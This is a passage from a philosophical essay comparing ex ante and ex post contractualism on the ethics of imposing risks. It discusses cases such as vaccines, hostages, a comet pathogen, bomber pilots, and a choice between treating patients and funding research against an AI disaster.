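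*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells an example by Sophia Reibetanz, an early defender of this position. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them will hit it and be badly hurt. Only you can operate the device that would remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. On the ex ante view, each labourer's complaint is 1% of 10, or 0.1, while yours is 1, so you may leave the mine there. If everyone knew which labourer would hit the mine, you plainly ought to remove it, and it is hard to see why not knowing who he is should excuse you.

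This case supports the ex post view better than the vaccine case does, because the labourers run a risk for your benefit, whereas each child who takes Vaccine 2 runs a risk for his or her own benefit.

Frick replies with the case of Clara, the only infected child, who takes Vaccine 2 for good reasons and dies. He thinks she has no complaint, and that a child who dies in the mass vaccination has none either, since that child faced the same odds and suffered the same fate. The only difference is that in the mass vaccination some child or other was nearly certain to die. That is a fact about other children, and contractualism is supposed to admit only reasons that concern the person complaining. Frick concludes that ex post contractualists are aggregating too, across possible outcomes.

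An ex post contractualist can answer that the other children don't make the complaint any stronger, and that their number only makes it certain that somebody will have one. But then Clara, if she dies, must also have a full complaint, and giving her Vaccine 2 was reasonable only because she probably wouldn't die. People who find it obvious that nobody wronged Clara will think this concedes too much.

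T. M. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. Suppose a rule let doctors force a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Before the draw, everyone might expect to gain from the medical advances, so nobody would have grounds to reject the rule. Frick responds by requiring that every stage of a policy be justifiable to each person at the time someone carries it out. The experiments fail this test because, after the draw, the doctors must act against the interests of a patient they can identify. Vaccine 2 passes because no later stage requires anyone to do this. Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

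Ex post contractualists also need a rule for cases where it isn't certain that anyone will be harmed. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes comparing the expected strength of the strongest complaint against each option. The expected strength is almost 8 for Vaccine 2, because someone is almost certain to die, so the rule still favours Vaccine 1.

The result changes if the risk is shared. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the whole supply of Vaccine 2 is useless, in which case all million children die, and otherwise it works perfectly. Each child's prospects and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, so the ex ante verdict doesn't change. But there is now a 99.9% chance that nobody will have a complaint against the vaccine. The expected strongest complaint against it falls to 0.001 × 8 = 0.008, while the figure for Vaccine 1 is 0.999 × 2, or about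 2. Rüger's rule therefore permits a vaccine that might kill every child and forbids one that will kill about 1,000, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a strange result for anyone worried about catastrophes. It arises because the strongest complaint is no stronger when a million people share it.

### Twenty-six hostages

Rüger's main objection to the ex ante view begins with a variant of Vaccine 3. Suppose doctors test all the children and find that exactly 1,000 have the fatal peculiarity, but then a computer failure permanently erases the names. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 1,000, so the ex ante view treats this vaccine just like Vaccine 2. Rüger thinks it is still like Vaccine 3 in every way that matters, because the same children will die.

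Frick accepts something close to this consequence. He says a government may use such a vaccine if a test to identify the children it would kill would be very expensive, because there are justifiable limits on what the government must spend on finding out. This condition at least stops officials from avoiding a cheap test so that they can claim not to know, but it doesn't help if the information can never be recovered.

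Rüger then imagines a villain who puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box or at the other 25, and if you refuse he will kill everyone. A bullet fired at the ordinary box will kill the person inside. The extra-heavy glass will deflect the bullets, but the debris will permanently disfigure each of the 25 hostages, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because she would lose 10 and each of the others only 0.5.

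Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the other boxes, it is about 9.52. The ex ante view therefore requires you to let him kill one person so that 25 others avoid a relatively minor injury.

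Contractualists reject aggregation largely to avoid conclusions like this. With *n* hostages behind heavy glass, shooting at the ordinary box is in everyone's ex ante interest when 0.5*n* is greater than 10, that is, when *n* is more than 20. A utilitarian who added up the injuries and compared them with a death would arrive at the same threshold.

Frick describes his approach as "counting the numbers without aggregating". Each hostage considers only his or her own prospects, and is less likely to be the one who dies the more hostages there are. The description is fair, since nobody's complaint is added to anyone else's. But the person in the ordinary box still dies in exactly the cases where adding complaints would have required it. Whether Rüger's charge of covert aggregation succeeds depends on whether contractualists object to the method of adding claims together or to its effects on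 people.

### The trapped miner

Rüger also thinks the ex ante view has no good explanation of why identified people should come first. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die in a collapsed shaft unless his employer spends all its available money on rescuing him. The money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other workers, saving two lives on average. Jones faces certain death, while each of the others would lose only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. On the ex ante view, his complaint is fifty times as strong as any of theirs, so the employer should rescue him.

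Frick takes this as a principled defence of giving priority to identified people. Rüger replies that Jones comes first only because he has the strongest complaint, and that knowing who he is doesn't in itself give him priority. The argument therefore can't explain why Zeta should live when the boxes are transparent and die when they are opaque. With opaque boxes, all 26 hostages have equally strong claims.

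Rüger also denies that ex post contractualists must abandon Jones. Frick assumes they would treat the two expected deaths as two certain ones. But if the safety measures give each of the 100 workers a 2% chance of being saved, they have only about a 60% chance of saving at least two people, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account.

Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) offers ex post contractualists a different reason to favour some potential victims. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one-sixth. Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because contractualism is about justifying oneself to actual people and there may be nobody in the box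 to whom you owe a justification. This doesn't help to choose between Vaccines 2 and 3, since all million children exist. The same reasoning also seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people, which Zameska regards as a general problem with contractualism's ban on aggregation.

The ban is also a problem for the ex ante view. If there were a million other miners instead of 100, the safety measures would save 20,000 lives on average, but Jones's complaint would still be the strongest. Frick concedes that his theory "goes too far" here, and Rüger reports that he would say the same about some much smaller number, perhaps around the 20 expected deaths in a mine with 1,000 other workers. Frick therefore treats contractualism as only one part of the morality of such decisions. Jones can justifiably demand to be rescued, but the much greater loss of life can override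 his demand. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that the ex ante view may not be a complete ethics of risk, though it identifies considerations that any such ethics should include.

Rüger finds this ad hoc. An ex post contractualist could equally say that Vaccine 1 is right in principle, but that leaving a million children on crutches is too great a loss to accept. If both sides can appeal to the total harm whenever their theory gives the wrong answer, it is unclear what either theory contributes. This appeal wouldn't help in the hostage case either, because adding up the harms also favours killing the person in the ordinary box.

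Frick's concession is perhaps less ad hoc than Rüger suggests, since threshold deontologists also let a large enough loss override a person's claim. But he then shares their problem of saying how large the loss must be.

### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He starts with a man who plays Russian roulette with somebody else's head. The victim has a complaint about the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he has a second complaint about his death. Suikkanen proposes assessing complaints at full strength after the outcome, as ex post contractualists do, but also counting complaints about the risks people had to live with. Contractualists may add up one person's complaints, because this doesn't combine the complaints of different people.

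A child who gets Vaccine 1 can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced certain paralysis. A luckless child who gets Vaccine 2 can complain about dying and about having faced a 0.1% risk of death. Suikkanen argues that if risks count for enough, the Vaccine 1 child's two complaints are together stronger, and the government should choose Vaccine 2. His view also distinguishes luckless children from doomed ones, because the doomed children faced a far greater risk before they died.

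Suikkanen doesn't say how much risks would have to count, but Rüger's scale allows a rough estimate. Measured from full health, paralysis is a loss of 2 and death a loss of 10, while the expected losses are 2 for Vaccine 1 and 0.01 for Vaccine 2. If a complaint about risk is worth *k* times the expected loss, Vaccine 2 wins when 2 + 2*k* is greater than 10 + 0.01*k*, so *k* must be more than about 4. That seems far too high, because a child whom the virus is certain to paralyse would then have a complaint about the "risk" of paralysis four times as strong as the complaint about the paralysis itself.

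Suikkanen thinks it is a strength of his proposal that some version of it will match whatever verdicts turn out to be plausible. But if we have to know the right verdicts before we can decide how much risks count, the proposal can't help us find them. He does give a further reason for rescuing the trapped miner when 100 others are at risk. People assure one another that they will help in an emergency, and someone left to die in a shaft can complain that he could not rely on this. With a million others at risk, he argues, always putting the rescue first would expose everybody to such serious danger that their complaints would outweigh the miner's.

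### Aircraft over Jeb's farm

The best-known objection to the ex post view, pressed by Elizabeth Ashford and others, is that it would forbid ordinary activities. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates it with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. About ten of them will be hurt, and the chance that nobody will be is about one in 22,000. Losing an arm is much worse for Jeb than giving up flying would be for any single passenger, so aviation has to stop if only the strongest complaint counts.

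Endörfer replies that ex post contractualists need to worry only about foreseeable harms, not every remote risk. He describes a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has a risk of roughly 1/*n*, and also when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. These standards differ, because if each of a million people has an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance that at least one is harmed is only about 63%.

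Whichever standard is right, the number of people at risk matters a great deal. One flight over a village of 1,000 people would be acceptable, because it will almost certainly hurt nobody. Thousands of such flights over different villages would together be unacceptable, though no villager would face a greater risk than from the single flight. An airline could ask why the government assesses all its flights together instead of one at a time. Defenders of the ex post view must answer this question, and Frick's separate gambles avoid the problem.

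Compensation is a more promising defence. If $500,000 would fully make up for losing an arm, and the airlines pay it to everyone injured by debris, then Jeb no longer has a complaint strong enough to justify grounding aircraft. Endörfer thinks the ex ante view gives a worse account of what the airlines owe Jeb. On that view, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so the airlines could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and owe Jeb nothing after the accident, which would be callous. An ex ante contractualist could reply that we have a separate duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer responds that a duty to drive Jeb to hospital is not enough, while a duty generous enough to replace compensation would also satisfy ex post contractualists, so the ex ante view would lose its advantage of being less restrictive.

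The defence works for Jeb because he survives and can be compensated, but no payment can make up for the deaths of the children killed under Vaccine 2. For deaths, ex post contractualists can use an argument that Suikkanen mentions, that aviation also saves lives. If a ban on flying would cause some patients to die waiting for a donated organ, people on both sides would have complaints of death, and the ex post view would no longer automatically favour the ban. So the objection probably fails against aviation as we know it. It still applies to activities that kill a few people and give everyone else only convenience or pleasure, and it applies to Vaccine 2, because no child dies under Vaccine 1.

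### What the thousand children can claim

Applying Feinberg's distinction to the case reveals two different claims that the doomed children have against Vaccine 3.

Each child whom Vaccine 3 would fail to protect can claim protection from the virus because the child is innocent, will die without help, and could live if the government chose Vaccine 1. This claim is non-comparative because it would be just as strong if Vaccine 3 failed all million children. Since the virus does the killing, the claim is one to be helped, and it may be weaker than an airline passenger's claim not to be shot down. But a government with a duty to protect its citizens arguably owes this help to every child.

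The unlucky children have the same non-comparative claim, so that claim can't explain why Vaccine 2 is acceptable and Vaccine 3 is not. Frick needs the ex ante view to explain the difference.

The 1,000 children for whom Vaccine 3 cannot work can also complain that they are the only ones left out. This complaint is comparative, and no child can make it against Vaccine 2 before the vaccination, because Vaccine 2 gives everyone the same chance. The complaint against Vaccine 3 holds even if officials reply that it also treats everyone equally by giving every child the same injection, because the children need protection, and the same injection does not protect them equally.

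The government could remove the comparative complaint by switching from Vaccine 3 to Vaccine 2, but the expected number of deaths would stay the same. The 1,000 children who would die under Vaccine 3 would get a 99.9% chance of living, and each of the other 999,000 would face a 0.1% chance of dying. Only Vaccine 1 protects every child's life and treats them all alike, but every child would lose the use of a leg.

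The comparative complaint is harder to judge when the computer loses the test results. As far as anyone can tell, every child has the same chance, so nobody can say beforehand that the government is leaving him or her out. Yet 1,000 of the children never had a chance, and if someone later recovers the records, their parents will learn that the vaccine could not have worked. Officials have treated these children fairly if fairness requires only having no reason to expect one child to do worse than another, but not if it requires giving each child a real chance of survival.

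## A comet pathogen and the loss of one man's leg

A child who gets Frick's second vaccine runs a small risk for their own benefit. Governments also expose large populations to small risks for other people's benefit, and then it is harder to say what each person at risk can claim. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines this problem using a series of cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In these cases, a comet is heading for the American Midwest with a pathogen that would soon kill millions of people. The government can contain the pathogen in two ways. One releases a hazard over Florida that will cause Bob Johnson of Boca Raton to lose a leg, because officials can't evacuate him in time. The other endangers the forty million people of California.

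Only the danger to California changes from case to case. In Dust, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a genetic predisposition that makes it fatal, and nobody knows who that is. In Wheel, a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will drop a ball on exactly one Californian, and nothing determines beforehand whom it will hit. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. Steuwer adds Gas, in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone in California.

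| Case | Risk to each Californian, as far as anyone knows | Chance that somebody dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

In Guns, there is also a 26% chance that at least two people die and an 8% chance that at least three do, which offsets the 37% chance that nobody dies.

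### A leg against ten lives

Steuwer thinks the intuitive answer in Dust is to choose Florida and let Bob lose his leg. The government could at least compensate Bob, as Endörfer proposes for people hit by falling debris, but it could not compensate a Californian who died.

Ex ante contractualists have trouble reaching this answer. On the scale from the vaccine case, where death counts as 10 and losing the use of a leg counts as 2, Bob's complaint is 2. Each Californian's complaint is 10 ÷ 40,000,000, or 0.00000025. Bob's is eight million times as strong, so on their view the government must choose California, and someone dies so that Bob can keep his leg. The same reasoning applies in Wheel, Guns and Gas, because each Californian's risk is the same.

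Steuwer then lets the wheel drop ten balls on ten different people. Each Californian's risk rises to one in four million, but Bob's complaint is still 800,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Adding another ball hardly changes the comparison. The complaints become equal only when each Californian has a 20% risk of death, which takes eight million balls. Up to that point, a contractualist who compares complaints one by one must let the balls fall, even if several million people die so that Bob can keep his leg.

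Adding up the Californians' complaints would avoid this, since forty million complaints of 0.00000025 come to 10. But contractualists have a well-known reason not to add up such small complaints. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many millions of people are watching. If we can add up the Californians' complaints, it is unclear why we can't add up the viewers' complaints too.

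In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka proposes discounting a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, rather than by the chance that any particular person will. In Dust and Wheel this chance is 100%, so the complaint against choosing California is 10 and Bob loses his leg. In Guns the complaint is about 6.3, which still exceeds Bob's complaint of 2. Otsuka can distinguish these cases from the football match because one person will suffer the whole loss if the hazard strikes California, whereas no viewer will lose more than fifteen minutes of football.

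### Chances and ignorance

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but thinks complaints should depend on objective chances rather than on probabilities that reflect ignorance. Before somebody tosses a fair coin, the objective chance of heads is 50%. Once the coin has landed and the person has covered it, he may still say that the probability of heads is 50%, but only because he doesn't know how it landed.

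In Dust, a particular Californian already has the predisposition and is certain to die if the government releases the dust. That person has a complaint of 10, so Bob must lose his leg. In Wheel, nobody has a complaint that strong, because each Californian really does have only a one-in-forty-million chance of being hit. The government may therefore choose California in Wheel, and also in Guns and Gas.

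Steuwer supports this distinction by imagining how the president might justify the decision to the victim. The president could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, born on 1 June 1975, or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Steuwer thinks these speeches are equally good, because each addresses one particular person, whose name and birthday have no moral importance. Contractualists care whether an act is justifiable to her, even if nobody can deliver the justification. But a speech to whoever the ball will hit, given before the wheel spins, addresses nobody in particular.

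Bob can also ask for whose sake he is losing his leg. In Dust this question has an answer, even if nobody knows it, but in Wheel it never will, because the wheel never spins if the government takes his leg. Otsuka accepts that there may be no fact about who would have died, but denies that this weakens the case for preventing the death by much. It is hard to see why the lack of such a fact should matter more than the certainty that somebody would have died.

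Steuwer's view is less attractive when the wheel drops ten balls. Before the spin, no particular Californian is certain to die, so the view allows the government to let ten people die to save Bob's leg. Steuwer argues that nobody can complain that the government failed to protect them from a risk they would have had to accept themselves. If Bob needed an ambulance to save his leg, any Californian would have to call one, even if there were a one-in-four-million chance that it would skid and kill the caller. An American's lifetime odds of being struck by lightning are more than twenty-two times as high.

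He also argues that anyone who wants to save the ten people must explain a cycle of preferences. Suppose a disease will make every Californian limp for two months, and a vaccine would prevent this but kill ten people at random. Most of us would use the vaccine, so we prefer preventing forty million limps to preventing ten deaths. We would also rather prevent the ten deaths than save Bob's leg, and rather save Bob's leg than prevent the limps. Steuwer breaks the cycle by giving up the preference for saving ten statistical lives over Bob's leg.

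Steuwer does allow some aggregation. Suppose a rescuer can go north and certainly save one person, or go south, where a coin toss will decide which of two people to save. Each southerner can complain about losing a 50% chance of life if the rescuer goes north, and he thinks claims this strong can be added together, so they equal the northerner's claim. The southerners can also complain that going north would make people's chances less equal. Steuwer would therefore go south, even though the rescuer already knows who is in the north.

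Partial aggregation doesn't help the ten Californians, because their complaints are far too weak to count against Bob's. Suppose a complaint counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as Bob's, which means a strength of at least 0.2. A Californian's complaint reaches that level when the risk of death is 2%, which takes 800,000 balls. Steuwer adds that, as in threshold deontology, a large enough loss of life can override an individual's complaint. Appealing to such a threshold is reasonable, but it would have to provide most of the justification for overriding Bob's complaint when the number of deaths is between ten and 800,000.

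### A victim nobody can name

Steuwer's view gives attractive answers in two cases that were difficult for Frick. When a computer erases the names of the 1,000 children a vaccine can't protect, those children are still doomed, so their complaints stay at full strength even though the government doesn't know who they are. Similarly, one hostage is already behind ordinary glass even when the boxes are opaque, so that hostage's complaint is just as strong when the rescuer can't tell who it is.

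A story about bomber pilots in the Second World War is a harder test. Steuwer takes it from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, only a quarter of the planes survived their missions. Under a proposed plan, half the pilots would fly with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the others would not have to fly. With 100 pilots, the plan would reduce expected deaths from 75 to 50, but it was rejected. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that people object to sending anyone to certain death.

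Steuwer then imagines that every pilot takes off without knowing which planes carry bombs, and that those who find their planes empty fly on to another base. Each pilot's risk of death, as far as he can tell, is 50% under the plan and 75% without it. Steuwer still finds the plan objectionable, since half the pilots are doomed from take-off. This case is less convincing than Dust, because a pilot who wants to live has good reason to prefer the plan, and 25 more pilots would die on average without it. The bioethicist Nir Eyal suggests that people dislike the plan because the commanders, rather than the enemy, would kill the pilots. Steuwer replies that he would react the same way if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders merely chose not to call the planes back.

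Timing also matters on Steuwer's view. Suppose the wheel picks a victim at noon, but the result stays secret until the ball falls an hour later. The government may choose California at 11:59, when no resident is doomed yet, but must take Bob's leg at 12:01, when one of them is, even though nobody has learned anything in between and the same number of people will die. Deciding before noon wouldn't avoid this if an official had to press another button after noon to release the ball, because Steuwer, like Frick, requires every stage of a policy to be justifiable. Zameska makes a related point about a loaded revolver, whose danger is a matter of chance before someone spins the cylinder and of ignorance afterwards.

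Steuwer can reply that losing a fair draw is different from never having had a chance. John Broome observed that people who miss out on a scarce good have more to complain about if they could never have received it. This explains why the doomed Californian's complaint may be somewhat stronger, but not why it should be forty million times as strong as it was two minutes earlier.

Another worry is that the laws of physics may determine everything in advance, in which case every victim is doomed. Steuwer answers that whether something is chancy depends on the level at which we describe it. A coin might land heads if someone flips it with a force of 0.18346 newtons and tails with a force of 0.18350, but nobody can flip a coin that precisely. People can only choose whether to flip it, and that choice leaves the result to chance. Car crashes are also chancy in this sense, so Steuwer's view can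 permit driving. It is stricter about a vaccine that kills people with an undetected genetic trait than about one that kills just as many through random mutations.

### When everyone might die together

Otsuka's approach doesn't give timing this much importance, but Gas is a problem for it. There is only a one-in-forty-million chance that anyone will die, so the complaint against releasing the gas shrinks accordingly. On this approach, the government should spare Bob's leg, even though the expected number of deaths is the same as in Wheel. Rüger's rule gave a similar result for a vaccine that might fail every child at once.

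Otsuka also argues that when we don't know how many people will be harmed, we should still prevent the greatest expected harm. This fits a principle that Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which holds that cases should be treated alike if they differ only in how the same expected loss is spread over the possible outcomes. The argument for it is that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether one person dies or millions do. But the strongest complaint is 10 in Wheel and almost nothing in Gas. A contractualist can treat the cases alike only by adding up the tiny complaints in Gas, which brings back the problem of the football match. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists must give up equal treatment.

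Another of his objections to discounting by the chance that someone will be harmed resembles the problem with flights over many villages, but here the answer depends on who decides. Suppose every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted water unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. If the state decides, the chance of at least one death is 63%, and the complaint against the chemical is far stronger than the complaint about losing a finger. If Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, decides for itself, the chance is only just over 1%. Each county might therefore be allowed to use the chemical even though the state is not.

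### Making small risks count

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects both standard views. In one argument against the ex ante view, a lottery will select a trillion of the quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy to be killed. We can save either those people or the left hand of Ted, a Californian. Each Andromedan has only a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is presumably too small to count against the certain loss of a hand, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted's hand. Francis treats this as a decisive reason to reject the view.

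Francis accepts partial aggregation and asks when a small risk of death is serious enough to count. Suppose a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers unless we save them, but if we do, Ted will certainly die. Francis thinks we clearly should save the 800. If so, each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death must count against Ted's claim against certain death.

Francis adds that whether someone's claim counts can't depend on how many other people have similar claims, since the point of limiting aggregation was to consider people one at a time. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore still count if they face a single shared risk, with a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million die and otherwise no deaths. On this argument, we should remove that risk rather than save 100 Texans from certain death, because the expected number of deaths in New York is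 800.

Small risks of death can't count in every way that certain death does. If they did, it would be wrong to drive a person with a broken finger to hospital, since the drive might kill a pedestrian. Francis distinguishes three things that philosophers usually treat as a single measure of a claim's strength: how much the claim adds to the total, whether it still counts when it competes with a stronger claim, and whether it can stop weaker claims from counting. A tiny risk of death adds little to the total and can't stop a broken finger from counting. But it still counts when it competes with certain death, because death is what the person might suffer.

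The Californians' claims therefore count against Bob's and add up to 10, while his is only 2. On Francis's view, the government should take Bob's leg in all four cases:

| View | Dust | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ex ante view | Keeps leg | Keeps leg | Keeps leg | Keeps leg |
| Steuwer | Loses leg | Keeps leg | Keeps leg | Keeps leg |
| Discounting by the chance that someone is harmed | Loses leg | Loses leg | Loses leg | Keeps leg |
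| Francis | Loses leg | Loses leg | Loses leg | Loses leg |

But if six people in Florida would each lose a leg, their claims would add up to 12, and Francis's view would favour them over the Californians.

Francis also replies to Steuwer's defence of letting the ten balls fall. Partial aggregation produces circular preferences even when nothing is uncertain, so Francis argues that they are not a special reason to neglect statistical lives. Steuwer prefers to describe the choice as one between a leg and many tiny risks, but Francis answers that it is equally true that ten people will die.

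But an example of Steuwer's counts against the idea that small risks of death always matter. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and one of them needs an ambulance that will impose a tiny risk of death on others. Steuwer thinks we shouldn't have to choose whom to save on the basis of that risk. On Francis's view we do have to, because the risk matters and nothing else separates the two options.

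Francis also accepts that enough migraines can outweigh a statistical death, which many people will dislike. On this view, if one random Californian will die unless everyone in a large enough population gets a migraine, we should prevent the migraines. Francis compares this with making in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution caused about 3.3 million deaths in 2015, and these systems account for roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet few people think airlines must remove the screens. Francis thinks this demand would be more plausible if the manufacturing process leaked a chemical that killed several known people with a rare allergy.

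### People who may not exist

Zameska thinks ex post contractualists should reject equal treatment for a reason that does not depend on how many people die together. The reason comes from the choice between firing the revolver and destroying the closed box, each of which has a one-in-six chance of killing someone. If the box is full, either choice is justifiable, because each potential victim has an equally strong complaint. If it is empty, firing the revolver endangers a real person for nobody's benefit. Destroying the box is therefore the only choice sure to be justifiable.

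The argument depends on treating an empty box differently from an empty chamber. If whether the box is occupied is independent of whether the chamber is loaded, there is a 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36 chance that firing the revolver would kill someone to spare an empty box, and the same chance that destroying the box would kill someone to spare another person from an empty chamber. Zameska would answer that the person facing the revolver exists in either case, and that we owe that person a justification whatever the chamber contains. This difference is real, but someone inside the box might not find it persuasive.

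The priority for people we know to exist differs from Steuwer's concern for the doomed. If a quantum device determines at the last moment whether the revolver fires, the person facing it isn't doomed, but Zameska would still spare that person and destroy the box.

In Dust and Wheel, somebody in California will certainly die, so Zameska's argument gives Bob no priority, and an ex post contractualist should take his leg. Guns and Gas are less clear, because everyone in California exists but possibly none of them will die. Zameska tends to regard statistical victims as people who may not exist, which would give Bob priority if he too stood to die. But Bob stands to lose only a leg, and Zameska doesn't settle what to do when the harms are unequal. Zameska suggests that we might discount a complaint by the chance that there is someone to make it. The complaint against choosing California would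 then be 6.3 in Guns, so Bob would lose his leg, and 0.00000025 in Gas, so he would keep it.

### What a name changes

Suppose that in Dust, shortly before the government decides, a laboratory discovers that Charlotte Williams has the predisposition. On the ordinary ex ante view, her complaint rises from 0.00000025 to 10 and everyone else's falls to zero, so Bob, who would have kept his leg, will now lose it. Steuwer thinks her complaint was 10 all along and the laboratory has only found out whose it was. For Zameska, a name matters only as evidence that we owe someone a justification, and in Dust the government knew this before the discovery.

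When the government and everyone at risk have the same information, Francis assigns claims according to the risks people believe they face. Learning that Williams is the one who would die therefore replaces forty million tiny claims with one large one. The total is still 10, so Bob loses his leg either way. But if the alternative to the dust were a very large number of migraines instead of Bob's injury, learning the name would change the decision. The migraines could outweigh the death before the discovery, but they no longer count once Williams faces certain death.

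Feinberg's distinction supports part of Steuwer's answer. Williams's claim not to be killed is non-comparative and doesn't depend on what officials know about her, so learning her name can't give her the claim. But every other Californian has the same claim, and the laboratory has only discovered whose claim the dust would breach. Frick could agree that Williams had her claim all along and still say that officials who couldn't identify her could give it only one forty-millionth of its weight. In Wheel, a laboratory couldn't identify the victim before the spin because nothing yet determines who it will be.

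If officials learn that Williams is the one at risk, they may also be able to drive her to Nevada before the dust arrives. Nobody would then have to die, and Bob would keep his leg. On any of these views, that is a strong reason to look for her. But if it is too late to move her, the ordinary ex ante view gives Bob a reason to hope that nobody opens the laboratory's report.

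## Treating ten patients or lowering the risk of a catastrophe

Bob Johnson was in no danger until the government chose to release a hazard over Florida. More often, paying to prevent a catastrophe means failing to help people who are already in danger. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes such a choice. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research that would reduce the risk of an AI disaster killing all hundred million people in a certain country from one in a million to one in two million.

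The research lowers the expected number of deaths from the disaster from 100 to 50, while the treatment saves ten people. Curran argues that Arthur should still fund the treatment, unless he is willing to add up people's claims without limit.

Curran is criticizing longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to improving the very far future. Longtermists argue that the future may contain so many people that even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to a vast expected benefit. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill put the expected number at 100 trillion or more. Curran grants that future people have the same claims as anyone else. Everyone in Arthur's example is already alive, so her objection doesn't depend on the common reply that people who don't exist yet have no claims on us.

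Feinberg's distinction doesn't separate the two groups either. If Arthur owes help to innocent people in danger, the patients and the citizens all have non-comparative claims to his help, and he can't satisfy them all.

### Four ways of comparing the claims

Curran considers the ex ante and ex post views, each with no aggregation and with partial aggregation. The simplest combination is the ex ante view with no aggregation. If a complaint against certain death has a strength of 10, each patient's complaint has a strength of almost 10. The research lowers each citizen's risk of death by one in two million, so each citizen's complaint has a strength of 0.000005. Arthur has to compare these complaints one at a time, and he should treat the patients because each patient's complaint is far stronger than any citizen's.

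Partial aggregation might favour the citizens, since their complaints add up to 500 and the patients' to only 100. But Arthur may add up the citizens' complaints only if each is serious enough to count against a complaint of certain death. To test this, Curran uses the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's idea that one harm counts against another only if a person may avoid suffering the first instead of sparing someone else the second. For example, you may refuse to save a stranger's life if doing so would kill you, but not if it would only give you a headache.

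Curran then imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Nobody else is around. Harry would run a very small risk of being hit and killed, but most people would think he must cross to help. If so, a tiny risk of death fails the test just as a headache does, and Arthur may not add up the citizens' complaints.

The example is persuasive about what Harry owes the child, but Harry is risking only his own life. A citizen who gives up her claim to the research can't give up her neighbours' claims, and the disaster would kill them all. It isn't obvious that Arthur can use a test for one person's sacrifice to decide how to treat a hundred million people.

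The ex post view seems more likely to support the research, because it is based on the deaths that will actually happen. If the citizens' risks were independent, Arthur could expect about 100 of them to die without the research and about 50 with it. Even counting the ten patients he failed to treat, the research would lead to about 40 fewer expected deaths. Curran accepts that an ex post theorist should choose the research in that case.

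But the risk is shared, so the disaster kills either a hundred million people or nobody, and there is no outcome in which the research saves 50. On Curran's version of the ex post view, there are a hundred million complaints of death, and Arthur must multiply each by the one-in-two-million chance that the research prevents the disaster. Each discounted complaint again has a strength of 0.000005, so without aggregation the view again favors treating the patients.

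For the remaining combination, the ex post view with partial aggregation, Curran asks what Arthur could tell the patients. With independent risks, he could say that saving them would leave about 50 other people to die, but with a shared risk, he is almost certain that nobody would die because he saved them. Curran writes that "mathematical expectations are not normatively significant in and of themselves." She thinks that adding up such heavily discounted complaints would be disrespectful to the patients, and that the sum would not correspond to anything Arthur expects real people to suffer.

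This reasonably explains why the two kinds of risk feel so different, but if treated as a rule, it has an alarming consequence when the probabilities are larger. Suppose a complaint counts against certain death only if it is at least a tenth as strong. Arthur would then have to treat the ten patients even if the research would lower the risk to each of the hundred million citizens by nine percentage points, saving nine million lives on average.

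### A volcano above a city

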